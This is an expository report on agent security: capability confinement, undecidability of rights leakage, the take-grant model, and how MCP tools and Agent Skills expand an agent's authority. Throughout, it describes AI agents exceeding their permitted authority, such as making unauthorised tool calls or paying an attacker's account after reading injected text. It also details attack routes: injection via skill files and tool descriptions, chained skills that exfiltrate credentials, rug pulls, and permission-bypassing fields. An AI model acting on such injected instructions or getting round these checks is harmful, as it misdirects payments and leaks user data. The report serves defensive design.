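The clerk's software checks the stamp to confirm that the factory has no connections to anything outside it. Without this check, an author could pass off any object as a factory and have it respond to `new` with a program already connected to the author's server. Only `make_factory` can apply the stamp, and the factories it makes contain only code, which is data, so the script's only references are the ones the clerk's software gave it. Nobody has to read the code to establish this. The code also stays secret, because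 the clerk can run it but cannot open the factory. The clerk and the author must both trust the same loader and the same `make_factory`.

KeyKOS used a more flexible factory. *Computer security system*, Hardy's (1986) patent on the mechanism, explains that a builder installs a program and the keys it needs, then seals the factory. From then on the builder holds only a "requestor key", which can be used to request a new copy of the program. A client who receives that key can pass it to a factory of his own for inspection. Under the patent's claims, the inspection checks whether the builder's factory contains any non-sensory keys outside a set that the client has approved. Sensory keys, such as the sense key, pass because a program can use them to read but not to change anything. Rajunas and colleagues call the other outside connections "holes". In their example, a dishonest builder includes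 a key to his own supply of storage so that the program can copy the client's data into it. The factory fails the inspection because it contains that key.

The inspection is practical because KeyKOS stored keys separately from data, so the factory only had to look where keys were stored. The inspection also permits one-way communication from a builder to his product. Miller notes that a manufacturer could ship a calculator that reads its formulas through a sensory key and improve those formulas later, without the calculator being able to send anything back. The builder of an invoice skill could update tax rates this way, but could also change how the script reads every invoice, and the client's original inspection would not detect the change.

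### Running the invoice skill

Confined in this way, the script can read invoices and return an answer to its caller, but it has no network connection and no reference to the mailbox or the payments tool. Two copies cannot communicate unless somebody connects them, so the clerk's software could start a new copy for each supplier and give it only that supplier's files. Then a hostile invoice from one supplier could not make the script reveal another supplier's prices.

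The script's answer still goes to the assistant's language model, so the script could return a sentence telling the assistant to pay a different account. Miller and Shapiro's "data diode" suggests a remedy. It is a variable that accepts only integers, with one facet for writing and another for reading. If the script can return only an amount and a due date, it cannot send the model a sentence. It can still return a false amount, because confinement limits only where a program's output goes.

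None of this applies to the skill's `SKILL.md` file, because the host doesn't load it as a program with its own references. The model reads the file as text and acts on it using whatever references the assistant holds, so a malicious instruction there has the assistant's authority even if the script beside it has almost none.

Confinement also fails for a service that is already running. If the author offers the invoice reader as a website instead of a script, the clerk cannot see what else the website is connected to. Miller and Shapiro say they do not propose to confine information given to such a program.

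### The Confinement Myth

Miller and colleagues use the term "Confinement Myth" for the belief that capability systems cannot confine a program. They trace its influence largely to a 1984 paper by Earl Boebert about military secrecy levels. One of the rules he considered, the \*-property, lets a program write only to files at its own level or above, so that secrets cannot move to a lower level.

Boebert imagined an attack that uses only access the rules allow. A low-level program holds a capability to write to a low-level file, and a high-level program may read that file. The low-level program writes its capability into the file as if it were data. The high-level program reads the file, obtains the capability and can now copy secrets into the low-level file.

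But it works only if any channel that carries data also carries capabilities. Most capability systems keep the two apart. In KeyKOS, pages held data and nodes held keys, and a program could not turn data into keys or keys into data. If the low-level file accepts only data, the low-level program can write a description of its capability there, but the high-level program cannot use that description as a capability. Miller and colleagues add that Paul Karger claimed in a 1988 paper that capability systems have "a fundamental inability" to solve the confinement problem, then reported eight pages later that KeyKOS had solved it with factories.

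Miller and colleagues acknowledge an important exception to this answer. Boebert's attack succeeds in systems where a capability is just a secret string of bits. Miller extends this to any machines that communicate over an open network without relying on a common platform. The network carries only bits, so a program that can send a message can also send the secret string that serves as a capability. An agent that uses online services works largely under these conditions.

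### What the patterns leave open

The arguments above cover only communication through references and messages. A covert channel uses something that was never meant to carry information. Rajunas and colleagues describe how a KeyKOS program could time its access to a shared memory page to learn whether another program had used it recently, or could check whether a shared service was busy. They expected other programs' activity to blur such signals, and believed that giving each program a simulated clock would close the timing channels, though IBM had done this only experimentally. A confined script would need an accomplice on the same computer to receive the signal, but even a slow channel could leak an eight-digit account number, which is only about 27 bits.

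Revocation cannot take back data that has already been passed on. The membrane code lets data through unwrapped, and Miller's comment there explains that data provides "only irrevocable knowledge". If the clerk withdraws access to the mailbox on Friday, the invoices that the assistant saved on Thursday remain in the folder, and the model may still have the text of the e-mails in its input. Revocation also doesn't return money the assistant has already paid.

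A revoker also closes only one route to the mailbox. The assistant might hold a second reference to it from an earlier task, or the host might keep the mailbox password in a file that the assistant can read. Deleting the mailbox would close every route, but the firm would lose mail it needs.

On a network, the forwarder can run on either the clerk's computer or the payment company's server. If it runs on the clerk's computer, revocation is reliable, but every payment has to pass through that computer. If it runs on the company's server, a broken connection can stop the revocation message from arriving, and the assistant can go on paying. Miller describes this as failing unsafe, because most lost messages only prevent something from happening, while this one leaves the assistant's access in place. He suggests a "dead man's switch", which turns the forwarder off when it loses contact with the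 person who controls it, so the assistant keeps its unwanted access only until the timeout expires. Tokens with an expiry date limit the damage in a similar way.

### Did any of this work in practice?

In *Do capabilities work?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, University of Auckland security researcher Peter Gutmann (2015) argued that ACLs are better than capabilities at expressing most of the results users want, such as keeping pay details within the payroll office. He wrote that Unix and Windows use groups and permissions because that is the most practical way. A few days later, he criticized the paper "Capability Myths Demolished", arguing that anyone can "demolish" myths by picking examples carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that need not work in practice or have already failed in deployment.

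He did not name a capability system that had failed, and the charge that the solutions are only theoretical is wrong about KeyKOS. In *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues date KeyKOS's first production use to January 1983, on an IBM 4341. They report that several of these machines ran for more than three years, through power failures, without a logical interruption of service. By 1986, according to Rajunas and colleagues, programmers created objects almost entirely through factories. This evidence comes from people who built and sold KeyKOS. It shows that the system was reliable and usable enough for paying customers, but not how well it resisted determined attackers, because neither paper reports an independent attempt to break it.

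Jerry Leichter complained in the discussion that the paper lets capability systems solve problems with clever additions but never considers what ACL systems could do with similar ones. He recalled that the VMS operating system combined a file's ACL with further lists for the running process, its group and the whole system. Bill Frantz, one of the KeyKOS developers, replied that the paper uses no extensions to the object-capability model, which several systems had implemented in the 1970s. That is a fair defence of the caretaker, which needs only objects and messages, but it doesn't answer Leichter's point that the paper compares typical ACL systems with capability systems at their best.

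Rob Meijer, who had spent about a decade trying to use capabilities in real systems, thought the comparison was misleading in another way. An ACL can express a rule such as "do not delegate" but cannot enforce it, because a program with access can always act on behalf of one without it. He had expected to find many useful policies that only ACLs could enforce, but came to believe there were few. He does not describe the experience behind this judgement in any detail, but the reasoning about delegation is sound.

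Gutmann's argument about adoption is stronger. The widely used operating systems did choose accounts and permissions, and KeyKOS remained a niche product. In *Do capabilities work?* (2015), another contributor argues that this happened because capabilities are extremely hard to add to a system that already has ambient authority, and that the attempt leaves "the worst of both worlds". Agent hosts face the same problem, since most of them run on ordinary operating systems and log in to ordinary web services. A developer can write the read-only mailbox in an afternoon, but this facet protects very little until someone makes sure that no script on the same machine can find the mailbox password, which is much more work.

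## What can be proved about a system whose rights keep changing

Even if no script can find a mailbox password today, one might tomorrow, because programs pass rights to each other, start other programs and gain new tools. The safety question is whether a particular program could ever obtain a particular right, starting from the system's current rights and following its rules for changing them. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system, but the answer is easy to compute for some useful sets of rules.

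### Commands that edit the matrix

Harrison and colleagues start from an access matrix and add a fixed list of commands that can change it. A command first tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are all there, it carries out a short list of operations, with no loops. There are only six operations: enter a right into a cell, delete one, create or destroy a subject (a program or user, which has a row), and create or destroy any other object (which has only a column). This command lets the owner of a file share it:

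```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

Commands can run in any order and with any names as arguments. A command "leaks" a right if it enters that right into a cell that lacked it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leaks that right.

A leak is not always harmful, since sharing a file on purpose is also a leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest that an owner run the test before granting a right. The owner adds the right to a copy of the matrix, deletes every "reliable" subject that could pass the right on but can be trusted not to, and checks whether the right can still spread. In the office example, this means deleting the clerk's software, which could hand the payments tool to anyone.

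### Why no algorithm covers every case

The proof uses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, a current state, and a table of moves. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues show how to build a protection system that imitates any Turing machine:

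- Each tape cell is a subject. Each subject has the right `own` over the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's state is another such right, and only the subject under the head has it.
- Each move is a command. Suppose the machine, in state *q* and reading *X*, should write *Y*, change to state *p* and move left. The command checks that a subject has *q* and *X*, deletes both, enters *Y* in their place, and enters *p* for the subject's left-hand neighbour.
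- When the head moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command can change the matrix at any moment, so the matrix simulates the machine move by move. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every system could therefore also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

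The construction needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. Without commands that create subjects or objects, the matrix has only finitely many possible arrangements, and an algorithm can search them all. But Harrison and colleagues show that this version is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take impractically long on large cases. Forbidding deletion doesn't help much either. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo that the question stays undecidable in systems that never delete anything, even if each command tests for at most two rights, but becomes decidable if each command tests for only one.

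Harrison and colleagues also found a decidable case, in which every command performs a single operation. They argue that commands test only for the presence of rights, so deleting a right never helps an attacker. No command can both create a subject and give it rights, so one new subject is as useful as many. This leaves a limited number of command sequences to check.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the proof wrongly assumes deletions can be ignored. Under the definition, for example, a right leaks if one command deletes it and another enters it again. They give a corrected proof, but the case it covers is still too narrow for most real systems, because even creating a file and making somebody its owner takes two operations.

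### What the result does not mean

The 1976 paper shows that the safety question is undecidable for some sets of rules. Miller and Shapiro, who call such rules "depressingly easy" to design, complain that people often read the paper as saying that the question is never decidable. They cite three protection systems for which researchers had proved it decidable. Harrison and colleagues had tried to prevent the misreading with a comparison to grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary context-free grammar is ambiguous, but people can still design a programming language and prove that its grammar is unambiguous.

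*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, makes a similar claim about agents, equating predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action with the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a related result by constructing, for any algorithm that labels agents safe or unsafe, an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicted. A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if it includes an interpreter, because the agent can pass a forbidden program to the interpreter as data. Limiting memory and running time makes the question of whether an agent is safe decidable, but it is again PSPACE-complete.

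The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper overstates these results, which are about what an agent will do. It may be impossible to predict which programs the assistant will run in its interpreter. But whether the interpreter can ever obtain the payments tool is a question about rights, and with suitable rules it has a definite answer.

### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed how fast that answer can be. They studied the take-grant model, which has one fixed set of rules. It represents a system as a graph. Some nodes are active, such as running programs, and others are passive, such as files. An arrow from one node to another carries labels for the rights the first has over the second. Besides ordinary rights such as reading, there are two special ones, *take* (t) and *grant* (g). Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy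 in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives the four rules, which only an active node *x* can apply:

- Take: if *x* has t over *y*, and *y* has some right over *z*, then *x* can acquire that right over *z*.
- Grant: if *x* has g over *y*, and *x* has some right over *z*, then *x* can give *y* that right over *z*.
- Create: *x* can create a new node, with any rights over it.
- Remove: *x* can give up any of its rights over another node.

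If two active nodes cooperate, a t or g arrow between them lets rights pass both ways. Suppose *x* has t over *y* and a right that *y* lacks. To get that right, *y* creates a new node *n* with t and g over it. Then *x* takes g over *n* from *y* and grants the right to *n*, and *y* takes the right from *n*. Active nodes linked by t or g arrows form a group called an "island", whose members can therefore share every right that any of them has.

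Rights can also cross between islands over a "bridge" of passive nodes. One kind of bridge is a chain of t arrows that all point the same way. The other has a single g arrow pointing either way, and any t arrows on either side point towards it. So an active program can obtain a right if and only if it already has the right, or islands and bridges connect it either to a node that has the right or to an active node that can reach the holder through a chain of t arrows. For a passive node to obtain the right, some active node must also be able to deliver it.

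An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows. It doesn't have to try sequences of rules, so it works even though programs can create new nodes without limit.

### Can the invoice skill come to make payments?

Suppose that this time the firm connects the payments tool first and installs the invoice skill afterwards. The clerk's software is reliable, so it stays out of the graph. The assistant can send messages to the skill's script, and those messages can include references, so the assistant has g over the script. The graph then has five nodes:

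```
assistant (active) -> mailbox (r), folder (w), payments tool (pay), script (g)
script (active)    -> folder (r)
```

1. Only the assistant has `pay` over the payments tool.
2. The assistant and the script are both active, and a g arrow links them, so they form an island.
3. The script can therefore obtain `pay`. It takes one step, in which the assistant grants it.

Before the firm installed the skill, no other active program in the graph could have received this right. The script started with only permission to read the folder, so checking the skill's own rights would not have revealed the problem. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system in which activating a skill doesn't grant the capabilities its tools need. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't determine what other programs could give the skill later.

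Now suppose the host starts the script itself and passes only data between it and the assistant. The g arrow and the island disappear. The graph has no t or g arrows left, so the script can never obtain `pay`, whatever the model reads or writes.

This answer depends on the folder holding only data. If the folder could also store references, the assistant might have g over it and the script might have t. That would form a bridge, so the assistant could put its payment right in the folder and the script could take it out. If the payment right were only a secret string, a data-only folder would be enough to pass it on, as with Boebert's attack.

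The answer also changes if the assistant writes or installs the script itself, because the create rule lets it have g over anything it creates. It could then always pass the right to pay to the script.

Snyder also asks when a program could "steal" a right, meaning obtain it without any original holder granting it. In the first graph the script can't steal `pay`, because it would need t over the assistant, and no program has that. The assistant would have to grant the right, but it can't be relied on to refuse, because a sentence in an e-mail might persuade it to agree.

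### Information travels further than rights

A program can learn a file's contents from another program without permission to read the file, as Bob can with the password file. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) calls this a de facto transfer. In a de jure transfer, the program gains the right to read the file. Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between permission and authority from this one.

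Bishop and Snyder add four rules for tracing such transfers and find another linear-time test. The test shows that the clerk's mail could still reach the script through the folder in the office graph without the g arrow.

### Two kinds of bound

Miller and Shapiro call a limit based only on the graph and its rules an arrangement-only bound. This implicitly treats every program in the graph as hostile and willing to cooperate with every other. A partially behavioural bound also accounts for what some programs are known to do, so it can be tighter. Either kind can apply to permission or authority.

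Adding a gate to the first office graph as a sixth node shows the difference. Only the gate has `pay` over the payments tool, and the assistant can only send requests to the gate. The gate's code pays accounts that the clerk has approved, up to a fixed amount per payment, and replies only "paid" or "refused".

| | From the arrangement alone | Knowing the gate's code |
|---|---|---|
| Can the script obtain `pay`? | maybe | no |
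| Which payments might the script cause? | any | payments to approved accounts, within the limit |

The answer about `pay` is "maybe" if we look only at the arrangement, because the assistant, the script and the gate form one island, and a hostile gate could hand over its right. The gate's code rules that out. Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting reliable subjects, which is a cruder way to use the same knowledge. If we delete the gate, no remaining subject has `pay`, but the graph also leaves out the payments the gate would make on request.

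These results suggest, but do not prove, a rule for agents. A language model that reads text from strangers should be given an arrangement-only bound, while a small deterministic gate can have a partially behavioural one. A bound on behaviour has to hold for every input, and an attacker chooses some of the model's input. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites tests of MCP agents with unauthorised call rates of 48.5 to 68.5% when only the prompt restricted them. Listing the allowed tools in the prompt reduced this to between 4 and 37%, and a proxy that filtered the available tools reduced it to zero. A low rate is useful for estimating losses, but it can't establish that an unauthorised call will never happen.

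If the assistant can both read private mail and send replies, an analysis that treats it as hostile will always show that the mail might leak, however well the model usually behaves. The clerk then has to accept that risk or add a check before one of the two tools can be used.

A gate's bound holds only for what the gate checks. In Lee and Lee's own experiment, protected data fields reached the model in all 105 cases when only the prompt said to protect them, and in none of 105 when code enforced the protection at the tool call. But protected values outside the named fields got through in all seven cases they tried.

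The gate's rules also have to be simple enough to analyse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that if rules can use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, no algorithm can always tell whether a policy ever blocks anything. It also identifies a decidable class of policies. Among other restrictions, rules in this class can compare counters only with constants, such as a fixed payment limit.

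A gate loses this advantage if another language model makes its decisions. In *ToolFence* (2026), an agent that needs a new right can only propose it, and tool output cannot approve the proposal. But the reviewer that approves it may be a separate LLM that reads arguments written by the first. Isolation probably makes the reviewer harder to trick, but the decision still depends on how a model behaves.

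Finally, the agent must not be able to change the gate's rules. Lee and Lee study companies that exchange data under machine-readable policies. An agent may draft a policy, but publishing it requires an approval that only a trusted service can issue, after a person has reviewed the draft. The agent therefore can't change the rules directly, so it can never gain a right that the published policies don't grant. Lee and Lee call this result "shallow by design" and warn that it doesn't cover the agent's influence on the person who approves the draft. They tested 90 single edits to a policy and the data classifications it relies on. Without filtering, 75 of them would have changed what the system allowed or required. Six of those 75 changed only how a data field was classified, so a reviewer comparing the old and new policy texts would have seen no difference.

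## How an agent's set of tools changes and what authority comes with it

A proof about changing rights assumes a complete list of the ways those rights can change. In an agent that uses MCP and Agent Skills, six kinds of event change the set of tools. The two specifications mostly describe the information the model receives after each event, but the agent's authority depends on the credentials stored in the host and on the account that runs the code. The table assumes a host with no authorisation gate.

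| Event | What the model newly sees | What authority follows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone connects a tool server | names, descriptions and argument formats of its tools | everything those tools can do with the credential the host sends |
| A connected server changes its list | any added tools, once the host fetches the list again | rights that the old credential already covered but no tool used |
| The agent searches a catalogue | descriptions of the matching tools | none if the host could already call them, otherwise the rights of any new connection |
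| Someone installs a skill | its name and description, then its full instructions when the agent activates it | no new rights for the session, but the skill's author can direct the ones it has |
| The agent writes its own tool | the new code or instructions, possibly in later sessions too | at most what the session already has |
| Someone removes a tool | one description fewer, after a refresh | unchanged until someone cancels the credential or blocks the call |

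### Connecting a server

Model Context Protocol calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. In the object-capability version of the office, the firm connected the payments tool, and the clerk then introduced it to the assistant. A host merges these two steps if it shows the model every connected tool and runs whatever the model requests. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a server may also run on the clerk's own computer, with the same access to it that the clerk has.

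A server may list only the tools that the caller's credential permits. If the firm gave the host a token for paying existing suppliers, the server could leave out the tool for adding new suppliers. It would still have to refuse calls to that tool made with that token.

Tool names cause a smaller problem. They should be unique within a server, but two servers can both offer a tool called `search`, and the specification warns hosts not to tell servers apart by their self-reported names. A host rule that allows `search` could therefore let through a tool the rule's author did not have in mind.

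### A connected server changes its list

Suppose the payments company's server at first offers `list_payees` and `pay_invoice`, and the clerk gives the host a token for the whole account. A month later the company adds `add_payee`. The token had always allowed adding payees, but the assistant previously had no tool for doing so. Now the stranger's e-mail could lead the assistant to add his account as a payee and pay him, even though nobody at the firm has changed anything.

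The server can announce the change with a `list_changed` notice, but the notice doesn't identify the tools that changed, so the host has to fetch the list again and compare it with its old copy. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server sends the notice only to clients that have opened a stream and asked for it. A client that reconnects to a local server has to ask again, because the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions. According to the list of changes for the 28 July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers also no longer redeliver messages missed on a broken stream. Each list now carries a freshness time, five minutes in the specification's example, and the host may reuse its copy until that time runs out. A host can therefore work from an outdated list even when the server follows every rule.

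None of these messages is a request for the user's consent, and the specification does not require anyone to approve a newly added tool. A host that does ask for approval may use labels supplied by the server to decide when to ask. A post on these labels suggests that a host might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only, and ask the user about one marked as destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Hosts must treat labels from untrusted servers as untrusted, but the firm presumably trusts its payments company. If the company marked `add_payee` as read-only by mistake, the assistant could use it without the user's approval. A server can also change what an approved tool does while keeping its name, which calls for a different defence.

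In an example from the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, calling one tool, `enable_search`, adds another, `search`, to the server. The server then notifies every client that has asked for such notices, so one user's call can change the tools that other users' agents see. The example appears to conflict with the July specification, which forbids the tool list from changing as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

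### Searching a catalogue

Tool descriptions take up space in the model's input. A host with hundreds of tools can leave out most of the descriptions and give the model a search tool instead. The model describes what it needs, and the host adds the descriptions of the best matches to the input. The tools section of the MCP specification defines requests for listing and calling tools but not for searching them, so the host or a server has to supply the search.

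If the host has already logged in to every service, a tool search changes only what the model can see, because the host would have run a call to any of those tools anyway. If the host connects to a service only after the search finds it, the search adds a right, and the model's query influences which one. The sender of an e-mail or the developer of a tool may also influence this, because the query may repeat words from the e-mail and the search compares the query with descriptions written by tool developers. It is safer to let the search return any description and have an authorisation gate decide on access.

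Agent Skills uses similar staged loading. At startup, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each. It loads a skill's full instructions when it activates the skill, and other files in the skill's folder only when it needs them.

Claude Code, a coding agent, can gain skills without anyone asking for them. According to Anthropic's documentation, skills stored in a subfolder load the first time the agent reads or edits a file there, and stay available for the rest of the session.

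### Installing a skill

Installing a skill means copying a folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the skill then runs inside the agent's existing session, with the shell, files, network access and credentials the agent already has. Although the session gets no new permissions, the skill's author gains authority over everything the session could already do, including making payments if the office assistant has the payments tool.

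How much authority this gives depends on the host. Li and colleagues report that the same `SKILL.md` runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local rights under Claude Code. They add that Claude Code has gained modes that restrict file and network access since Anthropic introduced the format.

A skill can also run a command without the model requesting it. In Claude Code, a skill's text may contain a marked shell command. Before the model reads the text, the program runs the command and replaces the command with its output, such as a list of recent changes to a project. In ordinary sessions on a user's machine, Anthropic disables this feature for skills downloaded from the user's online account but leaves it on by default for skills stored on the machine.

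Skills that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) describe a backup skill that copies passwords and keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. A web page with planted instructions could cause an agent to run one and then the other. They scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular code repositories, found two real combinations of this general kind, and confirmed both with working attacks. Reviewing a new skill on its own would miss these cases, so the review has to include the skills already installed.

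### The allowed-tools field

A skill's author can add a field called `allowed-tools` to `SKILL.md`. It looks like a restriction. The specification, however, defines it as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", marks it as experimental, and warns that support varies between agents. Suppose the invoice skill declares:

```
allowed-tools: Read
```

Pandey and colleagues report that in at least one major agent, the `allowed-tools` field removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool callable. With `allowed-tools: Read`, the assistant could read files without asking and could still call the payments tool under the session's existing rules, although a clerk might take the line to mean that the skill can only read files. If the author wrote `allowed-tools: Read pay`, the line could remove the prompt that might have stopped a false payment. The field gives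 the skill's author some control over which of the user's checks apply to the skill.

Some agents limit such grants. In Claude Code, a grant in a skill from the user's online account goes through the normal permission process, and an organisation can use a setting to disable the grant.

The similarly named `allowed_tools` option in Anthropic's development kit for agents works the same way. Setting it to `Read` approves reading in advance, and a separate permission mode determines what happens to every other tool. The `dontAsk` mode refuses unlisted tools, while `bypassPermissions` approves them all, including those that write files and run shell commands. By contrast, the `tools` and `disallowedTools` fields in the definition of a Claude Code sub-agent do restrict which tools it can use. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sub-agent with neither field ordinarily inherits every tool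 available to sub-agents.

Few authors use the skill field to declare tools. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. Of the 6,061 whose headers they could read automatically, 770 declared any tools. In 59% of those, the files in the folder could do more than was declared. The rate was 88% on ClawHub and 31% on skillsmp.

Skill authors don't have to list every tool, so "understated" does not imply that an author broke a rule. Pandey and colleagues contrast skills with phone apps and browser extensions, whose developers tended to request more access than they needed. Those developers had a reason to declare access because the platforms blocked whatever they had not requested, but skill authors have no such reason to declare anything.

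Across the whole sample, half the listings showed signs that they could run shell commands, and 13% showed signs that they could reach credentials. These figures come mainly from language models that read the files, so they are estimates of what the skills could do. The sample deliberately leaves out the most and least popular skills.

### How many skills are dangerous?

The supply of skills grew quickly. Pandey and colleagues cite one crawl of the skillsmp marketplace that found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and another that found 73,193 a month later. By March 2026, a third study had counted 238,180 unique skills across three distribution platforms and GitHub. Only the first two counts cover the same marketplace, and the difference between them may partly reflect how thoroughly each crawler searched it.

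Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the first of these crawls in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. They collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces and analysed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates, very short files, deleted repositories and non-English skills. Their scanner combined fixed rules with a language model and found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of these.

That number includes deliberately malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because Liu and colleagues' method cannot reliably separate the three. A skill can count as vulnerable if it does not specify the exact version of a software library it uses. They rated patterns in 5.2% of the skills as high severity and strongly suggestive of malice, but scanning the files cannot confirm the author's intent. Security-testing skills had the highest vulnerability rate, at 67.4%, but the sample deliberately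 included extra cases of rare problems, and many of those skills are supposed to contain attack code.

The scanner's errors matter less than the definition. On skills that people had labelled by hand, 86.7% of its alarms were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates held for the full set, the false alarms and misses would roughly cancel out in the total. Excluding the 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared could distort the count more, because platforms may have removed malicious skills first.

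A later study, also led by an author named Liu, ran suspicious skills to see what they did. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study collected 98,380 skills and confirmed 157, about 0.16%, as malicious by their behaviour. Pandey and colleagues explain that the team first scanned the files, then ran only the 4,287 skills that looked suspicious, in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait. The 157 are a minimum because skills that looked innocent in the scan never ran, and skills that waited for a particular date or user might have behaved well in the test. Still, the large gap between 5.2% and 0.16% comes at least partly from the difference between suspicious text and observed harm.

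Counts also differ for a single campaign, ClawHavoc, in which attackers uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub in early 2026. Ou and colleagues cite a March report by Cisco of over 800 such skills, roughly 20% of the registry. Gandhi and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,184 malicious packages, and Li and colleagues give "at least 1,184" for a campaign in February. The difference may come from the dates covered or from how repeated copies were counted. Neither count can be used to estimate how common malicious skills are in general, because a registry under attack is an unusual sample.

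The number of malicious packages is also a poor guide to how many people they reached. Li and colleagues describe a campaign that ran throughout July 2026 and stole keys and tokens from developers' computers and automated build machines. Its packages were installed more than 1.7 million times, but build machines often install the same software repeatedly, so the number of victims was probably much smaller. An accounts clerk's chance of being attacked through an invoice skill depends on where the skill came from and who else has used it, so none of these percentages measures that risk.

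### Tools the agent writes and tools that disappear

An agent with a shell can make its own tools by writing and running scripts. A script can do only what the agent could already do through the shell. But it may outlast the session, and other agents may use it without knowing why the first one wrote it.

When Claude Code's `/verify` skill, which checks that a program runs, has to work out how to build and start the program, it saves the steps that worked as a new skill, a set of instructions stored in the project. Later runs and other agents follow the saved skill, which replaces the built-in one if it is at the top level of the project. This avoids repeating the work, but if a planted instruction affected the first session, it could also affect later ones through the saved file. Calls that create credentials or whole machines are a harder case because they can give the agent rights it did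 not have before.

Removing a tool does not necessarily remove the authority that came with it. If the payments company withdraws `add_payee`, its server should answer later calls with an "unknown tool" error. If the clerk's host only hides the tool's description, calls to it may still work. In either case the payment token remains valid, and an assistant with a shell and access to the token might use it to contact the company's service directly.

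A skill can also continue to influence the model after it is removed, because instructions the model has already read may remain in its input. Claude Code checks the user's online account for changes about every 10 minutes while someone is working and every 40 minutes while the session is idle. After a check, it can remove a skill from a running session.

### Does anything check the call itself?

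An agent's software can check each tool call before running it, however the tool was added. In June 2026, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reported an audit of whether three widely available software packages do this by default: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit examined specific versions of their public source code to see whether ordinary code checks that a call's actual arguments are authorised and refuses the call if they are not.

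| Software | What it checks by default | What it does with the argument values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | that the tool exists and, usually, that the arguments have the right form | passes them to the tool, unless the developer adds a review step |
| LlamaIndex | that the tool exists | passes them to the tool, unless the tool's author has added a review step |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | that the developer's list and the access key allow this kind of action | forwards the amount, customer and similar details |

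None of the three had the check. To demonstrate the gap, the audit connected real LangChain tools to a mock merchant system and supplied a fixed model output containing a call to change the payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain ran the call and the account changed. A similar demonstration worked with LlamaIndex. The audit attacked no live service. Its finding about Stripe covers only the public toolkit, and Stripe's own servers may apply further checks.

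This result concerns the libraries' default behaviour, and according to the audit, they leave authorisation to the developer. That is partly unavoidable, because the people who write a general library cannot know which accounts a particular firm is willing to pay. But the library could block a payment tool until the developer supplies an authorisation rule.

The audit cites a companion test of how often 27 models would send such a call when an attacker presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60.3% of trials and 15 leading models in 18.9%, with large differences within both groups. The test ran in a sandbox, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the comparison between the groups.

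The July revision of MCP makes one part of the check easier. Requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, and Model Context Protocol says that gateways, which are servers that sit between agents and tools, can use it to authorise calls. But the account number appears in a header only if the server's developer marks that argument for copying. A gateway that reads only the tool's name can allow or block `pay_invoice` only as a whole, so the gap that the audit found remains.

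The audit's remedy, ScopeGate, is an authorisation gate that reads the full call. It checks in turn that the operator has listed the tool, that restricted arguments have approved values, that any amount is within a limit, and that a payment carries a key to prevent accidental repeats. It blocks the call if any check fails or an error occurs. ScopeGate blocked the payout change above and all 48 prepared attempts to bypass the gate, although an earlier version had accepted "not a number" as an amount. The same paper presents both the gate and these tests, so the tests need independent repetition.

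A gate of this kind handles most of the six events in the same way. A new tool may appear in the model's input, but calls to it fail until the operator writes a rule. The firm has to take extra steps when its work changes. ScopeGate's approved accounts have to come from data that no model has influenced, and they stay fixed for the whole conversation, so the clerk has to start a new conversation before the assistant can pay a new supplier.

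## Tying an approval to the exact tool that was approved

A clerk who clicks "allow" for `pay_invoice`, or an operator who writes a rule for it, has usually approved only a name. The server determines what that name refers to and can change it later. In a rug pull, a provider gets a tool approved under one description, then changes the tool for the worse while keeping its name. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* describes the basic form, in which a server rewrites an approved tool's description to include malicious instructions for the model.

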